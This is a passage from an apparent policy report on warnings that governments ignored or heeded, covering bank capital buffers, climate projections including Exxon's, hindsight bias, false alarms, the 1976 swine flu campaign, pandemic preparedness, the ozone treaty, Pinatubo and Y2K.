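Several of the ignored proposals became law after the crisis. In 2010 Congress required firms to trade many derivatives through clearing houses and report them to regulators, which addressed much of Born's concern. It also created a consumer protection agency to supervise mortgage lenders, although in 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the agency's staff. European rules now make banks defer a large part of senior bankers' bonuses for several years. Congress ordered American regulators to write rules on pay too, but they had not finished them by the end of 2024.

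The credit gap became part of the international rules for banks agreed in Basel in 2010. These created the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra cushion of shareholders' money that banks build up in a boom and may use in a crash. Under the standard guide, the buffer is zero until the credit gap reaches 2 points, and then rises in a straight line to 2.5 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points:

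buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8.

A gap of 6 points therefore calls for a buffer of 1.25 per cent. National regulators can depart from the guide and often need to, because a long boom raises the trend. The gap can then stay negative for years even while lending picks up again.

Rajan had discussed a similar idea in 2005, when the economist Charles Goodhart suggested making banks hold more capital against mortgages as house prices rose. Rajan called it ingenious but saw two problems. The lenders most involved in a boom have high share prices and can easily raise the extra capital, and banks can sell their loans to firms outside the rules.

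Regulators have used the buffer unevenly. The Bank of England had raised its buffer to 1 per cent before COVID-19 and cut it to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending. The Federal Reserve adopted its own version in 2016 but had never set it above zero by the end of 2024.

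## Warnings decades ahead of the harm: climate change

The crisis that Rajan described began two years after his talk, but climate scientists were warning of harm decades away. Governments therefore had plenty of time to act, but also found it easy to wait. Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide (CO₂), which lets sunlight through but absorbs heat given off by the ground. Adding more of it therefore warms the air near the surface.

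### From President Johnson to the IPCC

In November 1965 President Lyndon Johnson released *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report on pollution by the President's Science Advisory Committee. Five scientists wrote its appendix on CO₂. They had good measurements from Hawaii and the South Pole, where the concentration of CO₂ had risen by 1.36 per cent in five years. They expected it to be 14 to 30 per cent higher in 2000 than in the 19th century, and it was about 29 per cent higher.

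The scientists knew much less about what the CO₂ would do. They calculated that a 25 per cent increase could warm the surface by 0.6°C to 4°C, and admitted that "we cannot make a useful prediction" of the size or nature of the effects. Physics Today calls the appendix the first official warning from scientists to policy-makers, and quotes its conclusion that the changes "could be deleterious from the point of view of human beings". The only remedy the scientists discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans. It would be unfair to blame Johnson for not trying to cut fuel use, because they did not suggest it.

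A more precise warning came in July 1979, when nine scientists led by Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met because the White House had asked how far it could trust climate predictions. In *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, Charney, Arakawa and colleagues (1979) estimated that doubling the CO₂ in the air would eventually warm the world by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. They searched for overlooked effects that might cancel the warming and found none. They had to rely on physics because the world had, if anything, cooled since the middle of the century (World Economic Forum, *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago*, 2019).

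Charney's group also explained why waiting for visible warming was risky. The oceans might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades, and by the time people noticed it, a large change might be inevitable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw the study, wrote in the foreword that a wait-and-see policy "may mean waiting until it is too late".

Charney and colleagues expected atmospheric carbon dioxide to double by about 2030 if fossil fuel use grew by 4 per cent a year, 15 to 20 years later if it grew by 2 per cent, and well into the 22nd century if it stayed constant. They could not predict which regions would suffer most.

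Other experts advised the government to wait. In 1983 a National Academy of Sciences committee accepted Charney's range but concluded that the evidence did not yet justify moving away from fossil fuels. Its members included Thomas Schelling, who had written about Pearl Harbor, and the economist William Nordhaus. Officials who did little in the mid-1980s were therefore following respectable advice.

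On 23 June 1988, James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told a US Senate committee that he was 99 per cent certain the world was really warming. The first report of the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), published in 1990, projected warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing as usual. But it also said that natural variation might still explain the warming so far, and that scientists would probably need another decade or more to be sure.

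| Warning | Projection | Outcome or later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee, 1965 | 14–30% more CO₂ in 2000 than in the 19th century | About 29% |
| Charney and colleagues, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C of warming for doubled CO₂ | 2.5–4°C (IPCC, 2021) |
| Hansen's middle scenario, 1988 | About 0.3°C per decade | 0.2–0.25°C |
| IPCC, 1990 | 0.3°C per decade (range 0.2–0.5°C) | 0.2–0.25°C |

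Hansen and the IPCC both projected too much warming, partly because they expected some greenhouse gases to increase faster than they did. Hansen did not foresee how sharply the ozone treaty would limit some of these gases. But these errors were small compared with those in most of the warnings in earlier chapters. TEPCO's engineers, for example, had assumed an earthquake with a tenth of the energy of the real one.

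### What Exxon's scientists projected

The oil company Exxon, which became ExxonMobil in 1999, had its own climate researchers. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific publications by the company's staff, and found 16 temperature projections in 12 documents dating from 1977 to 2003. Exxon's scientists produced 12 of these projections, usually with academic colleagues, and copied the other four from outside researchers.

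The study compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019, in two ways. The simpler test was whether the projected warming per decade matched the observed warming, within the margin of error. The second test allowed for wrong guesses about future emissions by calculating

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in heating),

where heating means the extra energy that human activity traps, in watts per square metre, and 3.7 is the amount for doubled CO₂. A scientist who understood the climate but guessed emissions badly could fail the first test and pass the second. Some graphs contained several projections, so the study also counted each graph or table once.

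| Test | Projections that passed, out of 16 | Graphs and tables that passed, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Warming per decade | 10 (63%) | 10 (83%) |
| Implied response | 12 (75%) | 9 (75%) |

"Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections" is the source of the widely quoted finding that 63 to 83 per cent of Exxon's projections were accurate. Exxon's average projection was 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with an average of 0.19°C in 18 projections by academic and government scientists.

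Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error from assuming no warming. A perfect projection scores 100 per cent, and one with a quarter of the no-warming error scores 75 per cent. Exxon's projections averaged 67 per cent on warming per decade and the 18 others averaged 69 per cent. Hansen's three scenarios scored between 38 and 66 per cent.

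The earliest projection, which was also the worst, gave Exxon's executives their first warning. James Black, a company scientist, presented it to the management committee in 1977, in a graph that overestimated the warming. It scored minus 22 per cent on warming per decade and minus 49 per cent on implied response, so an assumption of no warming would have done better on both. But a confidential 1982 briefing, which circulated widely among managers, contained a projection that scored 82 per cent. In documents from 1979 to 1985, Exxon's scientists also estimated that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000. The IPCC announced in 1995 that it had detected a human influence.

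An ExxonMobil spokesman replied that people who say "Exxon knew" are wrong in their conclusions, and accused critics of presenting honest internal debate as a disinformation campaign. He did not dispute the numbers. The company also pointed to a 2019 judgment in New York that cleared it of misleading investors. But that case concerned how Exxon had accounted for the cost of future climate rules, and the judge said he was not absolving it of responsibility for climate change.

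Two of the study's three authors have given expert help to plaintiffs suing oil companies, so they are not neutral. Projections with wide error bars also pass the test more easily. However, the documents and temperature data are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison.

The study shows that Exxon's scientists knew about as much as other scientists, but no more. Five of the 12 documents were published papers, and Charney's group had given the White House a similar answer in 1979, so Exxon did not keep the basic science from governments. The more serious complaint is that Exxon told the public things its own scientists had contradicted.

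### Why each country waits for the others

Even a government that fully believed the Charney report had a reason not to cut emissions, because a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country.

Suppose ten identical countries can each spend $3 billion to cut their emissions. Each country's cut prevents $10 billion of damage, $1 billion in each of the ten countries. The table shows one country's net gain in billions of dollars.

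| | The other nine cut | The other nine don't cut |
|---|---|---|
| This country cuts | 9 + 1 − 3 = 7 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| This country doesn't cut | 9 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the country is $2 billion better off if it doesn't cut. If all ten governments reason this way, each gets nothing, although each would have gained $7 billion if they had all cut. Economists call this a collective action problem. Nobody in the example is ignorant or short-sighted, so better warnings would not help.

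Real countries are less alike, and a large one keeps more of the benefit of its own cuts. Governments also meet every year, so they can reward or punish one another. But the example describes the American position quite well. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or require cuts from rich countries but not from developing ones. That December, negotiators in Kyoto agreed on a treaty that set targets only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. Many of the 95 senators accepted that the world was warming but did not want the United States to pay for cuts while China and India did not.

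### How much a distant loss is worth today

The long delay also makes the harm look smaller. Economists convert a future loss L into its present value by discounting it at an annual rate r over t years:

present value = L ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ.

The present value is the sum that would grow into L if invested today at the rate r. For a loss of $1 trillion in 100 years, the present value depends heavily on r.

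| Discount rate | Calculation | Present value |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | $1 trillion ÷ 4.43 | $226 billion |
| 4.5% | $1 trillion ÷ 81.6 | $12 billion |

Under the cost-loss rule, a government certain of the loss should spend $50 billion now to prevent it if it uses the first discount rate, but not if it uses the second. The rates differ by only three percentage points, but the present value of the loss is 18 times as large at the first rate as at the second.

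Economists have argued about discount rates since 2006, when Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government. He estimated that inaction would cost at least 5 per cent, and perhaps 20 per cent, of the world's output every year, while prevention would cost about 1 per cent (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025). Nordhaus objected that these results depended on an unusually low discount rate.

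Stern and Nordhaus used the same formula for the discount rate, r = δ + ηg. δ is how much less we care about people merely because they live later, g is the growth rate of income per person, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and η at 1. With growth of 1.3 per cent, r is 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus chose δ and η so that r matched what investors earn. He set δ at 1.5 per cent and η at 2, so with growth of 1.5 per cent, r is 4.5 per cent.

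Stern has the better case on δ, since a person's date of birth seems a poor reason to care less about her. Nordhaus is right that a government that could earn 4.5 per cent elsewhere might leave later generations richer by investing there instead. But this only works if somebody makes the investment and passes it on, and it works badly for losses that money can't replace.

The dispute between Nordhaus and Stern explains less of the delay than one might expect. Nordhaus also wanted governments to tax carbon, starting at a low rate and raising it steadily. Most governments had no carbon tax when the two were arguing, so they were doing less than even Nordhaus recommended.

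### Doubt as a product

Fossil fuel companies also worked to make the science look weaker than it was. In 1988 an Exxon memo proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science. In 2000 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that nobody understood the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions. His successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that "the models simply are not that good" at distinguishing the effects of 450 and 600 parts per million of CO₂. Supran and colleagues point out that Exxon's 1982 projection put the difference at 1.3°C.

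Some uncertainty was real, as the IPCC admitted in 1990. But Exxon's scientists had given their projections error margins of about 21 per cent, close to independent researchers' 16 per cent, and none of those margins included zero warming.

The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, behaved similarly. Bommasani and colleagues describe a 1980 booklet in which the institute played down the risks of burning more fossil fuel. Six months earlier, an engineer, John Laurmann, had told the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

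Cigarette companies had used this method first. By 1954 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and one by the American Cancer Society had found a 52 per cent higher death rate among smokers. The companies' own research also found evidence of harm. In public they stressed the uncertainty and paid for organisations that called for more study. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product", because it was the best way to compete with the facts in people's minds. The companies did not have to prove that cigarettes were safe, because smokers could keep smoking and politicians could wait as long as the question seemed open.

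The US government required a mild warning on cigarette packets from 1966, after tobacco companies lobbied against stronger ones. In 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay 52 states and territories an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years in a settlement.

The oil companies' campaigns probably delayed action most in the United States, where climate change became a partisan issue. They can't directly explain why emissions grew so much elsewhere. China accounts for more than half of the world's increase since 1990. Its government never routinely denied the science, but it wanted cheap electricity. The tobacco comparison is also imperfect, because drivers who learn the truth about CO₂ can't protect themselves by selling their cars, as smokers can by quitting.

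Bommasani and colleagues, whom California's governor had asked for advice on regulating advanced AI, use the oil and tobacco industries to argue that governments should not rely on companies to describe their own risks. They want outsiders to check AI developers' claims, though they stress that the developers' motives may differ from those of oil and tobacco companies. Their oil example is weaker than they suggest. They think independent assessment might have led to better policy, but governments already had Charney's. (They also write that Exxon modelled warming "with 63%-83% accuracy", which confuses the share of projections that passed with how accurate each was.) Their advice may still suit AI better than oil, because outsiders often can't examine an AI model before its developer releases it, whereas anybody can measure CO₂ in the air.

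### Whether governments ignored the warnings

Governments did respond to these warnings. In 1992, two years after the first IPCC report, they agreed on a United Nations convention to prevent dangerous climate change, and nearly every country joined. The Kyoto treaty followed in 1997. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, almost all countries promised to limit their emissions and to hold warming well below 2°C. Because each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, countries could easily join the agreement and then break it.

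Subsidies may have achieved more than the treaties. From 2000 Germany guaranteed high prices for solar power, other countries copied it, and Chinese factories expanded to meet the demand. The cost of electricity from new large solar farms fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2024. In the ten-country example, this is like reducing the cost of a cut from $3 billion to $0.8 billion. Each country would then gain $0.2 billion by acting alone, so it would not need to wait for the others. Solar power has made a large part of the problem easier, though it does not yet solve it for steel, cement or aircraft.

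Projections of warming by 2100 have fallen as a result. The first row below comes from the IPCC and the others from the UN Environment Programme.

| Projection | Warming above pre-industrial levels |
|---|---|
| 1990, emissions growing as usual | about 4°C |
| Around the time of the Paris Agreement | 3–3.5°C |
| 2025, policies already in place | 2.8°C |
| 2025, if countries keep all their pledges | 2.3–2.5°C |

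Policy accounts for only part of the improvement, since some early projections assumed more coal than people were ever likely to burn. The pledges may also go unmet.

Emissions have kept rising. The world released about 22.7 billion tonnes of CO₂ from fossil fuels in 1990. For 2025 the Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated a record 38.1 billion tonnes, 1.1 per cent more than in 2024. Growth has slowed from about 3 per cent a year in the 2000s to less than 1 per cent over the past decade, and Britain has roughly halved its emissions since 1990. But temperatures depend on the total CO₂ in the air, so slower growth in emissions still means more warming. In 2024 the global average temperature was about 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels, the first time it had exceeded 1.5°C for a calendar year.

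Governments are now moving in different directions. China promised in September 2025 to cut its emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035, its first target for an absolute reduction. The European Union agreed that December to aim for a 90 per cent cut from 1990 levels by 2040, part of which it can meet by buying carbon credits from abroad. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, and President Trump said it would leave the 1992 convention too. In February his administration revoked the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the legal basis for most federal limits on them.

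By a rough calculation, if the world had merely held its fossil fuel emissions at the 1990 level, it would have released nearly 300 billion tonnes less CO₂ by the end of 2025. That would have made today's world only about 0.1°C cooler. But the extra emissions exceed all that the world can still release with an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, which the Global Carbon Project estimates at 170 billion tonnes.

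Governments did respond, but in the terms used for Armero, their response was too small and too late. Most of the effective response came after 2000, more than 20 years after Charney's estimate. Governments have probably avoided the worst of what the IPCC projected in 1990, but missed the chance to limit warming to 1.5°C without a very abrupt change.

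## Were the warnings clear at the time? Hindsight and false alarms

Anyone can compare the climate projections of 1979 or 1990 with later temperatures. The other cases depend more on judgement, and everyone who judges them knows that a disaster followed. Knowing this may make a warning seem clearer than it was. We also hear less about warnings that came to nothing, since few people write books about them.

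### How much knowing the outcome changes a judgement

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in 1975. He recalls in *Hindsight bias* that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced him. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes three experiments on students in Israel. The students read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Others read the same passage with a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred. Fischhoff assigned these endings at random, so most were false.

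Students who did not know how the war ended gave the British a 34 per cent chance of winning, while those told that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. Across 24 such comparisons, learning of an outcome raised its estimated chance by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Some of that increase might be reasonable, because a victory is evidence about which side was stronger. So in the other two experiments, Fischhoff asked students to set aside what they had learned.

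| What students who knew the outcome had to estimate | Average increase |
|---|---|
| How likely the outcome was | 10.8 points |
| What they would have said without knowing it | 9.2 points |
| What other students, who did not know it, had said | 8.7 points |

The last row is the most relevant to judging Kimmel or TEPCO's managers because it concerns what other people could have foreseen. The students also changed their minds about which facts mattered. Those told of a British victory, for example, gave more weight to a remark that British officers had learned caution.

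Researchers who later repeated the second experiment got mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen, Kwan and colleagues, 2021) found a clear effect among 890 people, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations across all comparisons pooled. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a second failure from 2024, but the two results are worded so similarly that they may come from the same data. An older review of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a small average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations.

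Hindsight bias is probably real but moderate. In Fischhoff's first experiment, people who were told the outcome gave it roughly double the odds. An effect of that size would make a disaster that looked 10 per cent likely beforehand look about 18 per cent likely afterwards. That could mislead an inquiry, but it would not make a remote possibility look like a certainty. Real disasters may distort judgement more than reading a paragraph about Nepal does, especially if they were unexpected, because Fischhoff found the largest effects for the least likely outcomes.

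### The warnings that nobody remembers

Selecting cases by their outcome can mislead us even if we judge each case correctly. Suppose officials face 1,000 possible disasters, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening. Their advisers warn of 90 per cent of the disasters that will happen and 10 per cent of those that won't.

| | Disaster comes | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 9 | 99 | 108 |
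| No warning | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Suppose that ten of 1,000 threats become disasters, and that officials receive 108 warnings, of which nine are right. A warning then raises the chance of disaster from 1 per cent to 9/108, or about 8 per cent. A historian who studies only the ten disasters will see that advisers warned of nine, miss the 99 false alarms, and conclude that officials ignored excellent advice.

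An enemy can deliberately make this worse. Copple writes that Egypt held yearly exercises near the Suez Canal from the late 1960s partly to get Israeli analysts used to seeing troops there. If such tricks raise the false-alarm rate in the example from 10 to 30 per cent, the chance of disaster after a warning is only 3 per cent.

A fair test of officials would therefore start from a list of warnings drawn up before the outcomes were known, and count how many came true. Hardly any of the cases in the earlier chapters have such a list. The credit-gap indicator, whose warnings came true about one time in seven, is an exception.

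An 8 per cent chance of disaster can still justify action. Under the cost-loss rule, a response is worthwhile if it costs less than about a twelfth of the loss it would avoid. Suppose each response costs $50 million and avoids a $1.2 billion loss if the disaster happens. Responding to all 108 warnings would cost $5.4 billion and avoid $10.8 billion in losses from the nine that prove correct. But the public would also see the government spend money on 99 disasters that don't happen.

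Expensive responses are harder to justify at 8 per cent, but officials can often check the warning first, ideally with an adviser who relies on different evidence.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In February 1976 a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Scientists found that he had caught a strain similar to swine flu and to the virus they blamed for the 1918 pandemic. Blood tests suggested that the strain had infected about 230 soldiers at the base. Few people under 50 had any immunity to it.

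David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country. On 24 March President Gerald Ford announced the campaign and asked Congress for $135 million. Insurers refused to cover the vaccine's manufacturers, so in August Congress made the federal government liable for injuries instead.

Vaccination began on 1 October. Within two weeks, three elderly people in Pittsburgh had died soon after their injections, probably by coincidence, and several states suspended the campaign. Ford had himself vaccinated on television to restore confidence. In November doctors began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December, after vaccinating more than 40 million people, about a fifth of the population.

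Investigators later identified 532 vaccinated people who had developed the syndrome, 32 of whom died. Some would have developed it without the vaccine, which probably caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or around 400 in all. The pandemic never came. Thousands of people claimed compensation, and the new administration removed Sencer in early 1977. Ford had lost the November election, but voters had many other reasons to reject him.

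The new health secretary asked two Harvard professors, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. They learned that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic at 2 to 20 per cent, but nobody had asked them for a number. Officials had also treated making the vaccine and injecting it as a single decision, and never settled what evidence would make them reconsider.

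On those odds Ford was right to order the vaccine. A pandemic in 1957 had killed roughly 70,000 Americans. Suppose the vaccinations given by December would have saved 10,000 lives in a similar pandemic. With a 2 per cent chance of one, they would have saved 200 lives on average, many more than the syndrome killed. But at a chance of about 0.3 per cent, they would have saved only about as many people as the syndrome killed, and by autumn the true chance may well have been lower than that. The virus had not spread from Fort Dix in eight months, which included the southern hemisphere's winter.

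Officials could have stored the vaccine and waited. Sencer objected that influenza might cross the country faster than health workers could vaccinate people. His objection was reasonable, but it weakened with each month that nobody found another outbreak.

The 2009 influenza pandemic brought similar complaints. In 2010 a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly accused the WHO and governments of wasting public money on vaccines and frightening people unnecessarily. Fineberg chaired a review for the WHO that found no evidence of misconduct. A pandemic did occur, so the 2009 warning was not a false alarm like the one in 1976, but governments had prepared for a much deadlier pandemic.

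### Warnings that prevent their own fulfilment

A correct warning can damage the forecaster's record if people heed it. Suppose officials in the earlier example respond to all 108 warnings and prevent six of the nine disasters. Three disasters then follow 108 warnings, so the advisers seem right less than 3 per cent of the time instead of 8 per cent. An official who trusts that record will respond less often, and more disasters will happen.

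But mistaken forecasters can also claim that their warnings prevented a disaster. Nobody has settled whether Israel's alert of May 1973 did so, but other claims are easier to check. In December 1999 border officers found explosives in Ahmed Ressam's car, so he was clearly dangerous even though no bomb went off. We can't credit the swine flu campaign with preventing a pandemic, because the virus had failed to spread for months before anybody received the vaccine, and countries without mass vaccination escaped too.

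### Whether the risk of pandemics is growing

After COVID-19, international bodies asked for much more money to prepare for the next pandemic. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* quotes a 2023 WHO handbook, *Managing Epidemics*, which says that epidemics and pandemics "are occurring more often, and spreading faster and further than ever".

*Rational Policy over Panic* (2024), by REPPARE, a research group at the University of Leeds, examined claims like this in eight documents from the WHO, the World Bank and the G20 group of large economies, and checked them against the underlying studies. REPPARE concluded that better diagnostic tests could explain much of the rise in recorded outbreaks since 1960, because doctors could not have told many small outbreaks apart from ordinary illness before those tests existed. Most of the data showed the rise levelling off after about 2000, and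 deaths falling in the decade before COVID-19. REPPARE wanted governments to gather better evidence before committing to new treaties and spending.

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) had already given reasons to worry more about pandemics in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. They simulated many possible epidemics and estimated that respiratory pandemics would kill an average of 2.5 million people a year. They put the annual chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3 per cent.

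The Leeds group replied in REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024) that tuberculosis, the deadliest endemic infectious disease, kills about 1.3 million people a year. It objected that the model relied heavily on deaths from before antibiotics and included pandemics larger than any in modern history. It added that one study the modellers cited for a rising trend in outbreaks had found a peak in the 1980s.

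REPPARE is right that the cited evidence does not establish a trend. Its objection to the average of 2.5 million deaths a year is also reasonable. A 2.5 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, which killed an estimated 22 million people, comes to an average of 550,000 deaths a year. Most of the 2.5 million must therefore come from deadlier pandemics, for which there is very little evidence.

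But preparing can be worthwhile even if pandemics are not becoming more common. The WHO and the World Bank estimated that preparedness would cost $31.1 billion a year in total. The IMF estimated in early 2022 that COVID-19 would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by 2024. If such a pandemic has a 2.5 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $345 billion a year, and preparedness pays for itself if it avoids 9 per cent of that loss. If the chance is only 0.5 per cent, preparedness has to avoid 45 per cent of the expected loss, which is much less plausible. This calculation leaves out deaths and the other uses that poor countries have for the money.

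Supporters of more preparedness also appeal to precaution. *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) argues that health agencies should act when the potential harm is large, even if the science is uncertain. It cites expert reviews of the responses to SARS and COVID-19, both of which blamed officials for waiting for sufficient evidence. Those reviews followed outbreaks that became serious, so they have the selection problem too. Neustadt and Fineberg, who studied an outbreak that died out, criticised officials for committing themselves too early.

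Both sides have potential conflicts of interest. The Brownstone Institute, an American organisation that campaigned against COVID-19 lockdowns, supports the Leeds group, as von Agris, Brown and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Closing the Deal*. Several of the modellers worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that sells disease monitoring.

### Which cases still stand

Some warnings seem clear only because we now know what they referred to, which makes them weaker examples. These include the brief of 6 August 2001 and many of the 87 warnings that Stalin received. Hindsight is less of a problem where officials wrote down the danger beforehand, because later knowledge cannot have influenced their words. According to Copple, Admiral Bloch, the naval commandant in Hawaii, told his superiors in December 1940 that a war with Japan would probably begin with an air raid on Pearl Harbor. TEPCO's staff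 called measures against a higher tsunami "indispensable" after the company's 2008 estimate. British officials wrote after Exercise Cygnus that the country was not ready for a severe pandemic.

Hindsight can influence which documents people look for. TEPCO disclosed its paper because people sued the company after the accident, and nobody has searched as hard through the files of power companies whose plants never flooded. A single alarming memo therefore proves that somebody saw the danger, but not that it stood out from the other dangers in the same files. This objection applies less to Cygnus, because the British government had ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks to the country for about a decade.

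Some critics blame the people who gave the warnings. The World Economic Forum's *How to get better at making warnings* (2021) criticizes experts for not saying how lethal or infectious a pandemic would be, or roughly when it would come. This is unfair to the British planners, who had estimated how much illness and how many deaths to expect from influenza. The article also advises experts to add vivid detail and avoid words like "could". That might persuade more readers, but a detailed scenario is less likely to come true than a general one, and experts who hide their doubts will seem to raise more false alarms.

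The risk of a false alarm is a better reason to hold back from an expensive response than from a cheap one. It helps to excuse Colombia for not keeping Armero evacuated for months, and central banks for not raising interest rates sharply. It does little to excuse TEPCO for not installing watertight doors, or FEMA for delaying its hurricane planning over travel expenses, because the doors and the planning would have been worth paying for even if most such warnings proved false.

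The evidence has a larger gap because this report covers only warnings that societies failed to act on. The cases show several ways governments fail to act on good warnings, but not how often they fail, because nobody has counted the warnings that governments heeded or rightly set aside.

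## Warnings that were acted on, and what explains the difference

Four well-documented cases can be partly compared with the failures. In three, people acted before most of the harm came. The fourth is a pair of treaties that followed the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Governments agreed to them in response to a disaster, not a forecast, so the treaties show how fast governments can move once the harm is plain, but not whether they would have acted on a warning beforehand.

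### The ozone layer

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift upwards, break apart in sunlight and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Nobody had yet measured any loss. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, but the chemical industry delayed wider controls for about a decade, according to the newsletter The Option Space. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. On 16 September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

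Governments soon strengthened the Montreal Protocol, the treaty limiting ozone-depleting substances, into a ban. Every country has since joined, and the world has phased out 98 per cent of these substances compared with 1990 levels. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover by about 2066.

The Option Space argues that the ozone hole led to a treaty only because the UN Environment Programme had already built a forum for talks, the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes for CFCs, and Secretary of State George Shultz pressed for a strong agreement inside an administration that disliked regulation. This is broadly right, but it makes the situation sound more settled than it was. DuPont backed international limits in 1986 but did not promise to stop making CFCs until 1988, and its substitutes for use in refrigerators were still in development. The negotiators also did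 not know what had caused the hole. Scientists were flying research aircraft through it during the final weeks of the talks, and two weeks after the signing they announced evidence that chlorine was responsible.

American support is less surprising given the estimated costs and benefits. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that if the United States carried out the protocol alone, it would gain about $1.4 trillion, mostly from avoided deaths from skin cancer, and pay about $21 billion. The gain was about 65 times the cost, whereas a country acting alone in the ten-country example in the chapter on climate change lost $2 billion. The exact figure deserves little trust because the agency was valuing lives saved over more than a century, but the benefits would still have exceeded the costs if the estimated gain had been 50 times too high.

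### The evacuation before Pinatubo's eruption

The Armero disaster helped save people in the Philippines six years later. After Armero, the US Geological Survey and the American foreign aid agency set up a team that could fly to a restless volcano with portable instruments. On 2 April 1991, steam explosions broke out on Mount Pinatubo, which had been quiet for about 500 years. The team joined Philippine volcanologists there later that month.

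Together they drew a hazard map and introduced five alert levels, each with a plain meaning. They also showed officials and residents a film of what eruptions do to people, which a French volcanologist had been making since Armero. On 7 June they raised the alert to level 4, meaning that a large eruption was possible within 24 hours. On 10 June about 14,500 people left Clark, an American air base near the volcano. By the main eruption on 15 June, the second largest of the century, about 60,000 people had moved away.

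A few hundred people died, most of them when roofs collapsed under ash soaked by a typhoon. The two agencies estimated that the warnings had saved at least 5,000 lives. They were judging their own work, but the figure is plausible because hot ash flows buried valleys where thousands had lived.

Chris Newhall and Raymundo Punongbayan, who led the two teams, later wrote that the margin had been narrow. Many officials were sceptical until early June, and the scientists worried about a false alarm. They had better instruments than the geologists at Armero, and the volcano grew steadily more violent, so they could wait until the danger was high and then ask people to leave for days instead of months. In the cost-loss rule, that raises p and lowers C. If Pinatubo had gone quiet for a year in mid-June, as volcanoes sometimes do, people might have drifted home and distrusted the next alert.

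### The year-2000 computer repairs

Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might have read the year as 1900 and miscalculated pensions, interest or expiry dates. The programmer Bob Bemer warned of this in 1971, to little effect. Managers began to take notice after Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, published the article "Doomsday 2000" in 1993. In February 1998 President Bill Clinton appointed a council to oversee the American repairs. The research firm Gartner estimated that the world would spend $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs.

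Very little went wrong. An American spy satellite system lost data for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs were necessary. The Australian economist John Quiggin thought much of the money was wasted, because countries and small firms that had done little fared about as well as those that had done a lot. He thought organizations could have fixed most faults as they appeared. Defenders of the repairs reply that the unprepared countries depended less on computers and benefited from corrected software that others had paid for. Real systems had also failed in tests when programmers set the clocks forward.

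Both sides may be right about different machines. Banks had good reason to repair their main programs in advance, because a bank that couldn't calculate interest would have been in serious trouble within days. Checking every lift and photocopier was probably a waste. The case shows that people can act on a warning of something that has never happened, but not that they spent the right amount.

### The nuclear conventions after Chernobyl

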